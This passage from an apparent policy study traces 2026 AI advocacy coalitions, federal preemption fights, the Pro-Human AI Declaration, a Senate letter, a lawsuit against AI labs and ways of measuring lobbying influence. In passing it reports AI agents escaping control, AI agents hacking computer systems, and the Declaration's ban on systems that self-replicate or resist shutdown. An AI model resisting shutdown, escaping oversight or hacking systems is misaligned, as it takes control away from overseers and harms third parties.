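A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the industry's supporters still needed Congress, and they began to offer something in return for preemption. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the House draft of June 2026 came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It would have frozen state laws on AI development but required audits of the leading laboratories twice a year. Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that it would also have put existing federal AI programmes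 into law.

A safety group complained to Roll Call that the draft did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI", although an existential-risk group might have been expected to accept the freeze in exchange for federal audits that SB 53 lacks. Unions and consumer advocates objected to the freeze itself, and House Democratic leaders rejected the plan within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Because these opponents had different objections, stronger federal rules might have divided them.

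### The Pro-Human AI Declaration, principle by principle

While resisting preemption, some of these groups also tried to agree on what they wanted. Participants wrote the Pro-Human AI Declaration at several workshops and settled the text after a meeting in New Orleans in January 2026, according to *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026). The Future of Life Institute hosted the effort and published the declaration in March. Individual endorsers include Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former chief strategist, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

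*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* has 33 principles under five headings. The seven under "Keeping Humans in Charge" are mostly the demands of existential-risk groups. They include an off-switch for powerful systems, a ban on systems that can copy themselves or resist shutdown, and independent review before highly autonomous systems are developed. They also prohibit developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be safe. By endorsing the text, SAG-AFTRA and the American Federation of Teachers went much further than any union had in supporting SB 1047.

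Another seven principles concern childhood, family and attachment to chatbots. They cover what parents' groups and religious conservatives care about most, such as testing chatbots for their effect on suicidal users and stopping AI from replacing family or faith communities.

Labour got less, since no principle mentions unions, collective bargaining, notice of job cuts or a right to appeal against an automated dismissal, which are the core of the AFL-CIO's programme. The closest principles are that AI's prosperity "should be shared broadly" and that changes to work need democratic support, both of which an employer could endorse. Privacy groups got a right for people to delete their personal data, even from training sets, and a ban on exploiting data about their emotions, but the text does not mention police use of AI, facial recognition or surveillance. Civil rights groups got the least,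 because no principle mentions discrimination, bias or equal treatment.

State laws do not appear in the principles either, although these groups shared the fight over preemption. The closest principle is that AI companies should not be exempt from regulatory oversight.

The signatories agreed only with "the spirit" of the principles, which made signing easier. The Project Liberty Institute, which works on how people can control their own data, added a note saying that the provisions on liability and competition would need more detail before they could become policy. A union that endorsed the superintelligence clause is therefore not committed to lobbying for it.

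Voters also supported the principles, according to a poll by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the issue. In the institute's *New Poll* (2026), 1,004 likely voters chose between pairs of opposing statements. Sixty-nine percent wanted superintelligence prohibited until proven safe. Hardin reports that 83 percent agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI, though few people would argue for the opposite. The institute was also spending up to $8 million on an advertising campaign in five states, including Iowa, Kentucky and Michigan.

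A separate body with a similar name, the Pro-Human AI Coalition, is a standing organisation with staff and more than 50 members. Its slogan, "Big AI has lobbyists. Humanity has a Coalition", defines it by its opponent. It plans to coordinate policy work in the states, in Washington and abroad, and to develop messages that turn worry into action. The five organisations on its steering committee are the Future of Life Institute, Project Liberty, the Omidyar Network (a philanthropic organisation), the non-profit Ergo Impact and Mila, a Canadian AI research institute. The committee includes no unions or civil rights groups, so a narrower range of groups sets the Coalition's priorities than endorsed the Declaration.

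### The letter to the Senate

By September 2026 the groups had a specific text to argue about. On 14 September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that senators were negotiating a draft that would override state AI laws, create a duty of care for AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Two days later, 20 organisations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's Republican and Democratic leaders.

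They made three demands, which they called a minimum:

1. The government, and not AI companies, should set binding and enforceable safety standards for advanced AI.
2. Independent evaluation of advanced models should be compulsory, including before a company uses a model internally.
3. Federal law should be a floor, so that states stay free to add stricter rules.

The first two would improve on the leading laboratories' voluntary commitments. The third targeted the draft's override of state laws. In July 2025 the subject had been preemption alone. Now the signatories were also telling senators what they wanted in a federal law, and that they would not give up state laws to get it.

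The letter's diagnosis is that of existential-risk groups. It cites that summer's incidents of AI agents escaping control as evidence of catastrophic and possibly existential danger. Consumer Reports, best known for testing products, signed it, as did Common Sense Media. In Benford and Snow's terms this is frame extension, with consumer and children's groups extending their frames to include extinction risk rather than existential-risk groups extending theirs to consumer and children's issues. The letter mentions child safety on chatbots and whistleblower protection only as other measures that deserve attention, and it does not mention jobs, privacy or discrimination.

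### Who signed and who did not

The table sorts all 20 organisations behind the letter and the main endorsers of the Declaration by their first concern. Some could go in more than one row.

| Kind of group | Declaration, March 2026 | Letter to the Senate, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | AFL-CIO Technology Institute, American Federation of Teachers, SAG-AFTRA | None |
| Privacy | None of the leading groups | None |
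| Civil rights | None of the leading groups | None |
| Existential-risk | Future of Life Institute, ControlAI, Pause AI, Alliance for Secure AI | 6: Future of Life Institute, Alliance for Secure AI, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, FAR.AI, Humans in Control, Secure AI Project |
| General AI policy | Encode, Center for AI and Digital Policy | 2: Encode AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation |
| Consumers and corporate power | Public Citizen, Tech Oversight Project, Economic Security Project | 6: those three or their lobbying arms, Consumer Reports, Public Knowledge, Demand Progress Action |
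| Democracy and veterans | Common Cause, Protect Democracy | 3: Common Cause, Issue One, Common Defense |
| Children and young people | Parents RISE!, Heat Initiative, Design It For Us | 2: Design It For Us, Common Sense Media |
| Religious and conservative | Institute for Family Studies, Congress of Christian Leaders | 1: Institute for Family Studies |

Ten of the letter's 20 organisations, counting sister organisations, had also endorsed the Declaration. These ten come closest to a stable core. None of the labour bodies or religious groups that endorsed the Declaration signed the letter.

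EFF, EPIC, the ACLU, the NAACP, the Leadership Conference and the Algorithmic Justice League signed neither document. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* does have some endorsers from the privacy camp. One is the Center for AI and Digital Policy, founded by Marc Rotenberg, who also helped found EPIC. Another is Meredith Whittaker, who runs the foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal and signed as an individual. Either could act as a broker between the privacy groups and the declaration's other endorsers.

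Groups seldom explain why they did not sign something, so their reasons have to be inferred. The most likely reason is the content of the two texts. A civil rights group that signed the letter would endorse a list of minimum safeguards that includes no protection against discrimination, and a union would endorse one that does not cover work. Such groups may also fear that a senator who has satisfied the letter's demands will consider AI dealt with. The organisers may not have asked them, or they may have preferred to write their own letters. Disagreement over preemption is not a reason, since the ACLU, EFF and the AFL-CIO had all opposed the 2025 moratorium.

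### Why bias divides and secrecy does not

Conservative support may have depended on leaving out discrimination. Jacobson and colleagues (mentioned in the section on persuasion) examined how AI became partisan in state legislatures between 2019 and 2022. They surveyed 129 legislators in 44 states and traced four laws through hearings and votes.

The parties in the survey agreed on generalities but disagreed about methods and about police use of AI. Sixty-five percent of legislators wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between parties, and 73 percent thought its social and ethical risks were a major concern. Two-thirds of Democrats preferred formal regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Fifty-one percent of Democrats thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, compared with 18 percent of Republicans.

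The four laws show how agreement was won or lost:

| Law | What it dealt with | The vote |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Software that assesses defendants before trial | Unanimous, after the sponsor dropped a requirement to show that tools were free of bias |
| Illinois, 2019 and 2021 | AI analysis of video job interviews | Bipartisan for notice and consent; some Republicans opposed a later duty to report applicants' race |
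| Colorado, 2021 | Discrimination in insurance pricing | Along party lines |
| Colorado, 2022 | Facial recognition by police and schools | Bipartisan |

Supporters of Idaho's bill on risk assessment software first warned of racial bias. When opponents denied any bias, the Republican sponsor argued instead that nobody could see inside the "black box". The bill passed, and its main requirement was public access to the software's documents. The bail bond industry helped write it because the software could put bail companies out of business. An industry threatened by a technology can thus be an ally in regulating it, as Hollywood's unions and some of its companies may be.

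Jacobson and colleagues conclude that four things can trigger party loyalty: how campaigners define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who speaks for the bill, and which existing policy field it falls into. They call choosing the field "subsystem shopping", which differs from venue shopping because the institution stays the same. In Colorado, adding schools to the bill on police facial recognition helped keep it from becoming an ordinary dispute about crime. All six academics who testified on that bill supported it. In the insurance case, the witnesses were mostly trade associations on one side and civil rights and consumer groups on the other.

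Opponents of the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws could present it as an attack on states' rights and child safety, two causes with Republican supporters. The danger from superintelligence is also a new issue that isn't tied to either party, whereas racial discrimination has been a partisan issue for decades. Conservatives therefore find it easier to work with existential-risk groups than with civil rights groups, even though civil rights groups have more evidence of harm.

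Only about 2 percent of the legislators approached took part in the study, and 65 percent of those who did were Republicans, compared with 54 percent of all state legislators. The researchers looked only at bills that passed, so they missed any that bias or another trigger had killed. The four laws also differ in many ways besides how supporters described the problem. For example, insurance companies are richer and better connected than Clearview AI, which alone might explain Colorado's party-line vote.

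### Elections

In 2026 both sides began to spend on candidates through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future had more than $100 million, from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a rival super PAC began in June with about $5 million from technology workers, unions and parents, and hoped to reach $15 million.

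The 20-to-1 ratio overstates the industry's advantage, because the industry was divided. In February, Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. The donation also makes it harder to describe the industry as the campaigners' shared opponent, since their richest ally in the elections was one of the companies they wanted to regulate.

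Unions joined this effort, although they had not signed the letter to the Senate. Donors can help defeat a hostile candidate without agreeing on what a bill should contain, just as groups could oppose the moratorium without such agreement. But the Guardrails Alliance is less politically mixed than the Declaration's endorsers, because two Democratic operatives, Shaunna Thomas and Leah Hunt-Hendrix, run it. In October, Guardrails Action warned candidates of "active, mobilized opposition" if they did not commit to safety regulation. Gold (2026), in *Progressive groups lay out AI demands for candidates*, attributes this threat to progressive groups.

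Democrats won control of both houses of Congress in November, but it is hard to say how much AI had to do with it. According to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), from the newsletter Transformer, industry campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well, but AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. A group that mostly backed Democrats would have had a good record whether or not its money mattered, because Democrats did well nearly everywhere that year.

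### The lawsuit of November 2026

On 12 November, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, asking the court to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) lists the plaintiffs as Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI, the Heat Initiative (which campaigns for children's safety online) and the Irreplaceable Education Fund. The first three had endorsed the Declaration, and Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI had also signed the letter to the Senate.

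The complaint relies on California's unfair competition law. The plaintiffs argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems that AI agents have hacked. They cite the companies' own acknowledgements that the technology could one day destroy humanity. They also say that they had to divert staff and money from other work to deal with the threat. This last claim matters because a private plaintiff under this law must have lost money or property, and California's Supreme Court decided in 2023 that an organisation can meet that requirement by showing that it diverted resources.

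Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit* (2026) names biological weapons and cyberattacks in its headline, so a consumer group founded by Ralph Nader is now making an existential-risk argument to a judge. The suit goes further than any bill in Congress, and a court may be reluctant to halt an industry when legislators have chosen not to. But as with the moderators in Nairobi, a case that survives the first objections could force executives to answer questions under oath.

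The case also depends on the preemption fight because it rests entirely on state law. A federal law that overrode state rules on AI development might block it, depending on the exceptions Congress wrote. Earlier proposals usually exempted laws that apply to every business, but the companies would dispute whether that exemption covers using such a law to halt AI development.

### What is in the bills

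Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). By 4 December, Congress had three serious proposals on the most advanced models, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

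| Demand | SAFE AI Act (House, both parties) | MONITOR Act (Senate, Democratic) | FRONTIER Act, revised (House, Democratic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding standards set by government | Yes | Developers need approval before release | No binding federal safety standards |
| Independent evaluation | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
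| States may go further | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on the race to superintelligence | The regulator may cap how fast capabilities grow | No direct limit | No direct limit |

The first three rows are the demands in the September letter, and the fourth comes from the Declaration. The SAFE AI Act meets all four at least in part. It would also meet another of the Declaration's demands by making developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. However, most of its measures would start only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider its biggest problem.

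In June, Trahan co-wrote a draft that would have frozen state laws for three years. The clearest change in her revised FRONTIER Act is that it leaves stronger state laws in place. Obernolte, the Republican who co-led the original version, is not formally a sponsor of the new one, possibly because of this concession to the states.

The SAFE AI Act has one Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. She and her Democratic partner, Sara Jacobs of California, support the same clause on state laws for different reasons, much as farmers and temperance activists had different reasons to campaign for clean food. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs calls the bill "a floor – not a ceiling" that lets states protect their people better, while Maloy says it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards.

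All three bills deal with companies that develop the most advanced models. A union that wants to bargain over scheduling software, or a civil rights group that wants hiring tools tested, would still need another law. But these groups benefit from the clause that protects state laws, because they are most likely to get such rules from the states.

### Can the left and right stay together?

The alliance has survived several attempts at preemption, and the Institute for Family Studies signed both 2026 documents alongside progressive groups. President Trump has mostly encouraged companies to police themselves, but Swenson reports that he is open to more guardrails, and the White House has told leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by the end of December. Republicans who support mandatory audits now have less reason to fear seeming disloyal to him.

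But each step from principles towards law has had fewer conservative supporters. Several conservative and religious groups endorsed the Declaration, one conservative group signed the letter, and one Republican sponsors a bill. Jacobson and colleagues would predict this, because binding rules, licences and new regulators are the tools that divide the parties most. They suspect that early agreement on AI was partly a "pseudo-consensus", in which Republicans accepted light rules to prevent heavier ones and Democrats accepted them as a first step.

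A victory could also weaken the alliance. If Congress passes a law that protects stronger state rules, the threat that united these groups will fade, and they will have to argue about what the rules should be. Democrats will control the Senate from January 2027, but most bills there need 60 of the 100 votes, so passing such a law will still require Republican support, as well as Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

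If the SAFE AI Act reached a committee in 2027 and a Democrat proposed an amendment requiring tests for racial bias in hiring software, civil rights groups and many unions would finally have a reason to join the campaign. Evidence from Illinois and Colorado suggests that some Republicans would have a reason to leave. Existential-risk groups would then have to decide which of the two they could do without.

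## How much influence the coalitions had

A group has influenced a decision if the decision would have been different without it. Whether the group got what it wanted doesn't show this, because a union may win a law that the government had already planned, and a privacy group that ends up with a bad law may have prevented a worse one. Researchers therefore have to compare the actual decision with the one that would have been made without the group, which nobody can observe.

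### Why influence is hard to measure

Several actors often want the same outcome. Unions, parents' groups, existential-risk groups and Republican governors all opposed the moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate removed in 2025. The vote would probably have gone the same way if any one of them had stayed out.

Groups also have reasons to exaggerate. A campaign that depends on donations needs victories to report, and ControlAI reported one when the exemption for foundation models failed. A campaign may also explain its defeats by overstating its opponents' power, a tendency Sabatier calls the "devil shift". SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* says that lobbying by technology companies worked, and that the AI Act ended up with codes of conduct for general-purpose models instead of strict binding rules. France, Germany and Italy did propose codes of conduct, but the final Act has binding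 duties for these models.

Power can also keep an issue off the agenda. The political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued this in 1962, and Matthew Crenson later studied an example in two neighbouring steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949. Gary, where U.S. Steel dominated the economy, waited until 1962. Crenson found that the company had hardly needed to lobby, because local politicians expected it to object. Someone reading only Gary's records would have found no dispute. In AI policy, the equivalent is a bill on hiring software that a legislator never drafts because she expects employers to block it.

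### Preference attainment

Preference attainment compares what a group asked for with what the final decision gave it. A researcher places the possible decisions on a scale, marks the group's ideal, and calculates:

Preference attainment = (distance from the ideal at the start − distance at the end) ÷ distance at the start

A score of 1 means the group got everything it wanted, 0 means nothing changed, and a negative score means the decision moved away from the group's position.

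In this invented example, 0 on the scale means no limits on police facial recognition and 100 means a complete ban. A privacy group wants 100. The first draft of a law is at 40, which is 60 points from the group's position, and the final law is at 55, which is 45 points away. The group's score is (60 − 45) ÷ 60, or 0.25.

The score would be the same if a court ruling had already forced the government to tighten the law to 55. The table shows how much the group's real effect could vary.

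| What would have happened without the group | Final law | Score | Real effect of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The law stays at 40 | 55 | 0.25 | 15 points |
| A court ruling moves it to 55 | 55 | 0.25 | None |
| Police lobbying moves it down to 30 | 55 | 0.25 | 25 points |
| Police lobbying moves it down to 20 | 40 | 0 | 20 points |

In the last row, the group prevented a large loss but scores zero. The formula doesn't work for a group that starts with the law it wants, because it divides by the starting distance, which is zero. The organisations that defended the AI Act's public database in 2026 were close to this position.

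Modest demands also produce high scores. If an association of facial recognition suppliers wanted the law at 60, its distance would shrink from 20 to 5 and it would score 0.75, three times the privacy group's score, even if it had never contacted a legislator.

Measured influence also depends on the starting point. The campaign against biometric surveillance scores close to zero when measured against the Commission's draft, since the final Act was similar, and below zero against the Parliament's text of June 2023. It would score well against the law before any ban existed, except that the campaigners believed data protection law already made mass scanning illegal.

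Researchers reduce these problems by scoring many groups on many issues, so that some of the luck averages out. Averaging doesn't help if groups tend to campaign for causes that are already popular, because popularity would then raise every score.

Influence is simpler to measure where officials have to answer comments. US agencies must respond to significant comments on a proposed regulation. *DOCKET* (2026), a test for AI tools that help process such comments, used language models to read the replies. Agencies agreed with 25 percent of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11 percent and disagreed with 35 percent. *DOCKET* concludes that comments have an impact, but an agency can agree with a comment that praises what it already intended to do, and the figures leave out comments that agencies ignored.

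### Comments on the US AI Action Plan

The Trump administration did not have to answer the 10,068 comments it received on its AI Action Plan in early 2025. In *The People Have Spoken*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) describe what the commenters wanted. They read 45 submissions closely and used a language model to label each of the comments with its type of sender and two of six outlooks, such as "accelerationist" or "safety advocate". In a trial, two models agreed on the type of sender about 99 percent of the time and on the outlook about 85 percent of the time.

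Industry mostly wanted light rules, more energy and computing infrastructure, and a federal law to replace state laws. Companies rarely mentioned discrimination. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights wanted legally enforceable audits for bias, and EFF wanted public notice and comment before government bodies buy AI systems.

The paper appeared in June 2025, a month before the plan, so it describes the demands but not their outcomes. The plan gave industry more of what it had asked for than it gave civil society groups. It directed agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding on funding, and it promoted open models, as Meta and IBM had wanted. It did not include the Leadership Conference's audits or EFF's procedure, and it recommended deleting references to diversity and misinformation from the government's guidance on AI risk. It also called for testing the most advanced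 models for national security risks, which Anthropic had requested.

This apparent win for industry may not be a result of its comments, because President Trump had ordered the removal of "barriers" to American AI in January, before his officials asked for comments. Companies may have agreed with a plan whose direction was already set. They may also have influenced that direction earlier, during the election campaign, but a study of the comments could not detect that.

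The paper also provides less evidence about campaign groups than its categories suggest. Its "civil society" category accounts for 9,318 of the 9,583 comments the researchers kept, but it includes private individuals, trade associations, PepsiCo and JPMorgan Chase. The researchers discarded 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague, including one that called AI "a huckster scam". Another 463 got only one label. Most of these were hostile to AI, and some called for development to stop. If researchers drop the most hostile comments before measuring who got their way, the government will seem more responsive than it was.

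*Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) looked for signs that officials had responded to comments in three other consultations, in the United States, Australia and Colombia, chosen partly because these governments publish the comments they receive. Non-profit organisations sent 17 of the 326 comments in the United States, 65 of the 447 published in Australia and three of the 73 in Colombia. The study found little evidence that officials in any of the three countries had used the comments. Officials can change a draft without explaining why, so a comment may have had an effect even if it received no public answer. But without an answer, groups cannot learn which of their arguments worked.

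### Process tracing

Palmiotto used process tracing to study the AI Act. In this method, the researcher starts with a claim, such as "this letter changed the minister's mind", and asks what evidence should exist if it is true. The claim must first pass what political scientists call a "hoop" test, which it would fail if the letter arrived after the minister changed position. "Smoking gun" evidence would be unlikely to exist unless the claim were true. An example is an internal email in which the minister's adviser says that the letter changed the minister's mind.

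ControlAI's claim to have defeated the exemption for foundation models is doubtful, because the Parliament had already voted for binding rules. The Future of Life Institute's claim to have put general-purpose models on the agenda is plausible, but no decisive evidence for it has emerged.

The strongest evidence of the coalitions' influence is the wording of the city bans on facial recognition. Brian Hofer copied San Francisco's text for Oakland, and other cities later asked for it. This shows how the laws got their wording, but not that the councils would have done nothing without the coalition. Anyone offering another explanation would have to show where else the councils would have found a text.

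The method depends on access to documents and people. Corporate Europe Observatory used freedom of information requests to get Google's and Microsoft's position papers from the Swedish government, and minutes of a meeting between Microsoft and the Commission. Campaigners did best in the European Parliament, but its members do not have to answer such requests, so the records that could confirm the campaigners' influence are among the hardest to get. Interviews can fill some of the gaps, although politicians prefer to credit the arguments that persuaded them rather than the people who made them.

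Tracing one decision also takes months, and the result may not apply to others. Palmiotto's study explains why governments won on policing, but a researcher would have to start again to explain the code of practice.

### Comparing texts over time

Researchers can cover many more documents by counting the themes in groups' submissions and in official documents from different dates, then checking whether the official documents have moved closer to the submissions.

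In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) examined 63 documents on AI that the US federal government published between 2016 and 2020 and featured as key strategy. He labelled over 4,100 paragraphs by the problems, solutions, events and frames they mentioned. The ethics frame appeared in 57 documents and the innovation frame in 59, which was a success for people who had campaigned for attention to bias and rights.

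The coalitions had less success with the details. Innovation was the most common frame in 40 documents and ethics in only 12. Forty-one documents mentioned fairness or bias, but fairness, inequality, human rights, vulnerable people and the alignment of AI with human values together made up only about 16 percent of all mentions of problems. More than half of the mentions of solutions were about cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and adoption, access to data, and training.

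| What the documents mentioned | Number of documents, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| Ethics frame | 57 |
| Experts | 57 |
| The public | 46 |
| Public engagement as a concrete solution | 24 |
| Public opinion | 13 |
| At least one protest, scandal or disaster | 10 |

Agencies often treated ethics as a means to another end, such as getting the public to trust AI so that people would use it. Wrongful arrests and sexist hiring software were in the news in those years, and city councils were banning facial recognition, but federal documents rarely mentioned such events. Many documents recommended training workers to deal with the effects of automation, but very few proposed changes to taxes or the social safety net. For labour groups, these may be issues that stayed off the agenda.

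Drawing on Kingdon's theory, Schiff suggests that officials can adopt a technical fix for privacy or bias more easily than a plan to reduce inequality, which some would find politically unacceptable. Schiff adds that agencies stick to their usual work, so the road safety agency deals with safe cars. If so, campaigners gain more when they offer a specific solution that an agency already has the power to carry out.

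The study does not measure campaigners' influence directly. Schiff did all the coding alone and covered executive agencies but not Congress or lobbying. He also treated the five years as one period, so the results show how much attention ethics received but not whether that attention grew after a campaign.

For *What Survives Legalisation?*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Lake (2026) searched 326 position papers from the Commission's 2020 consultation for phrases that signal a theme, such as "fundamental rights" or "certification", and used the results to sort the papers into six clusters with similar priorities. He then measured how closely each cluster's mix of themes resembled that of the Commission's 2020 White Paper, an early policy document, and that of the final AI Act of 2024.

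The cluster on technical governance, such as standards and certification, lost the least similarity between the two documents, and the industry and innovation clusters lost the most. The rights cluster, in which non-governmental organisations wrote 43.5 percent of the papers, came in between. Lake attributes this to the need for EU law to consist of duties that authorities can enforce. A demand for a certificate or a specific ban can be written into law, while a demand for "trustworthy" or "competitive" AI has to be narrowed first.

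Several features of the method weaken this result:

- A search phrase identifies a subject and not an opinion. Lake's own examples include a sentence by IDEMIA, a company that sells biometric technology, about informing citizens of the "benefits of facial recognition". A demand to ban facial recognition would count towards the same theme.
- The words that signal the governance theme include "regulation", and the AI Act calls itself "this Regulation" throughout. Unless Lake's cleaning of the texts removed that phrase, some of the Act's shift towards governance is only a habit of legal drafting.
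- Lake reports in one place that about nine percent of sentences matched a theme, and in another that about half did.

Lake acknowledges that the comparison cannot show causes, which would require process tracing. The thesis is more persuasive as advice, since a coalition can't easily change how the EU writes laws but can write its demands as duties. The 114 organisations did this in 2021 by proposing amendments.

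Campaigners also compare texts. Corporate Europe Observatory & LobbyControl (2026) found that the Digital Omnibus closely matched the demands of large technology companies. A fair test would also count the demands that failed. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) quotes Meta's complaint that the Omnibus "falls significantly short" of the overhaul the company wanted. The Commission also had its own reason to delay, since the technical standards were late.

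### What industry spends

Companies have far more money for lobbying than most campaign groups. Published totals for Brussels differ mainly because they cover different numbers of companies.

| Who | Yearly spending on EU lobbying | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|
| The whole digital industry | €151 million (2025) | €97 million (2021) |
| The 23 biggest spenders in technology | €73 million (May 2026) | About €46 million (2020) |
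| The ten biggest spenders | €49 million (2025) | €40 million (2023) |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft | Over €35 million (2025) | Not given |

The first row comes from Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025), the second from LobbyControl, the third from Euronews (2025) and the last from SOMO. All of them draw on campaign groups' research, which mostly uses what companies declare in the EU's register. The companies' figures cover lobbying on all EU legislation, not only AI. LobbyControl suspects that some companies declare too little, but it also found at least 16 large declarations that seemed implausibly high. No comparable total exists for campaigners, because non-commercial groups declare their overall budget but need not estimate what they spend on lobbying.

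Companies also had more meetings with officials than civil society groups did. In 2025, companies accounted for 40 percent of meetings with the staff of EU commissioners, business associations for 29 percent and non-governmental organisations for 16 percent, according to LobbyControl. The share for non-governmental organisations was 22 percent under the previous Commission. Large technology companies had 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of the Parliament in the first half of 2025 (Marinescu, 2025, *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation*). The 138 participants in the Commission's workshops to prepare the Digital Omnibus included 114 companies and nine civil society organisations.

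The Parliament's meetings were not much more balanced when it wrote its position on the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory counted 277 AI meetings reported by members in 2023. About two-thirds were with companies and trade associations, and one in ten was with civil society. Yet in June that year the Parliament voted for a complete ban on live facial recognition in public places, so frequent meetings with members do not guarantee companies their votes.

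Research on lobbying in general has reached similar conclusions. A team that included Frank Baumgartner followed 98 issues in Washington and reported in 2009 that the side with more resources won only slightly more often, partly because most issues had wealthy organisations on both sides and existing policy usually survived, whoever opposed it. This is less reassuring for AI campaigners, because their opponents are often the only rich participants. The tendency of existing policy to survive also helps companies wherever no AI law exists yet.

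### Do safety demands serve large companies?

Some critics accept that campaigners have influence but say the campaigners use it on behalf of the companies they oppose. The American economist Bruce Yandle named this idea "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983. In parts of the United States, Baptists supported laws against Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, which gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, made money from these laws because the legal shops had to close for the day.

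In a 2023 essay, the investor Marc Andreessen applied this to AI. He cast people who warn of catastrophe as the Baptists, and executives who want government licences to protect them from competition as the bootleggers. The mechanism is plausible because safety rules often have fixed costs. If testing a model hypothetically cost $5 million, that would be 0.05 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, and half of revenue for one with $10 million.

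Some AI companies have asked for rules. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful models. In its comments on the Action Plan, Anthropic asked for compulsory national security tests and stricter export controls, which would also hold back its foreign competitors. Businesses that stood to gain from regulation have also joined campaigns on other kinds of AI. The bail industry in Idaho helped write a law that made rival software more transparent. In Virginia, companies won an accuracy test for facial recognition that established suppliers could pass.

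However, most of the largest companies lobby against strict safety rules, which they should support if the rules protected them. In the submissions that Carvão and colleagues read closely, OpenAI, Meta and Google wanted federal law to override state rules, and Anthropic was a notable exception in pressing for safety. Google and Microsoft also asked for weaker duties in papers they sent to EU governments, which suggests that they were not opposing rules in public while welcoming them in private. Within weeks of asking the Senate to require licences, Altman said that OpenAI might leave the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act.

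Campaigners have designed their proposals to target the largest companies. California's SB 1047 covered only models above a threshold of cost and computing power, and Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. In the EU, both existential-risk groups and AI ethics researchers opposed a disclaimer that would have let large developers pass their responsibilities to smaller customers, which companies seeking to profit from regulation would have wanted. Thresholds like SB 1047's may protect small companies less over time, since a fixed limit on computing power will cover more developers as computing gets cheaper.

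The objection is stronger against a bargain over preemption. A large company might accept federal audits if the same law cancelled stricter rules in 50 states. Campaigners who had asked for the audits would then have helped it get weaker regulation overall. The 20 organisations that wrote to the Senate in September 2026 guarded against this by insisting that states stay free to set stricter rules.

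A company can profit from a rule whether or not the danger is real, just as bootleggers gained from Sunday closing laws whether or not drinking on Sundays harmed anyone. Legislators can judge a proposed test by what it would detect and who would pay for it, and they can lower its cost for small companies without dropping it.
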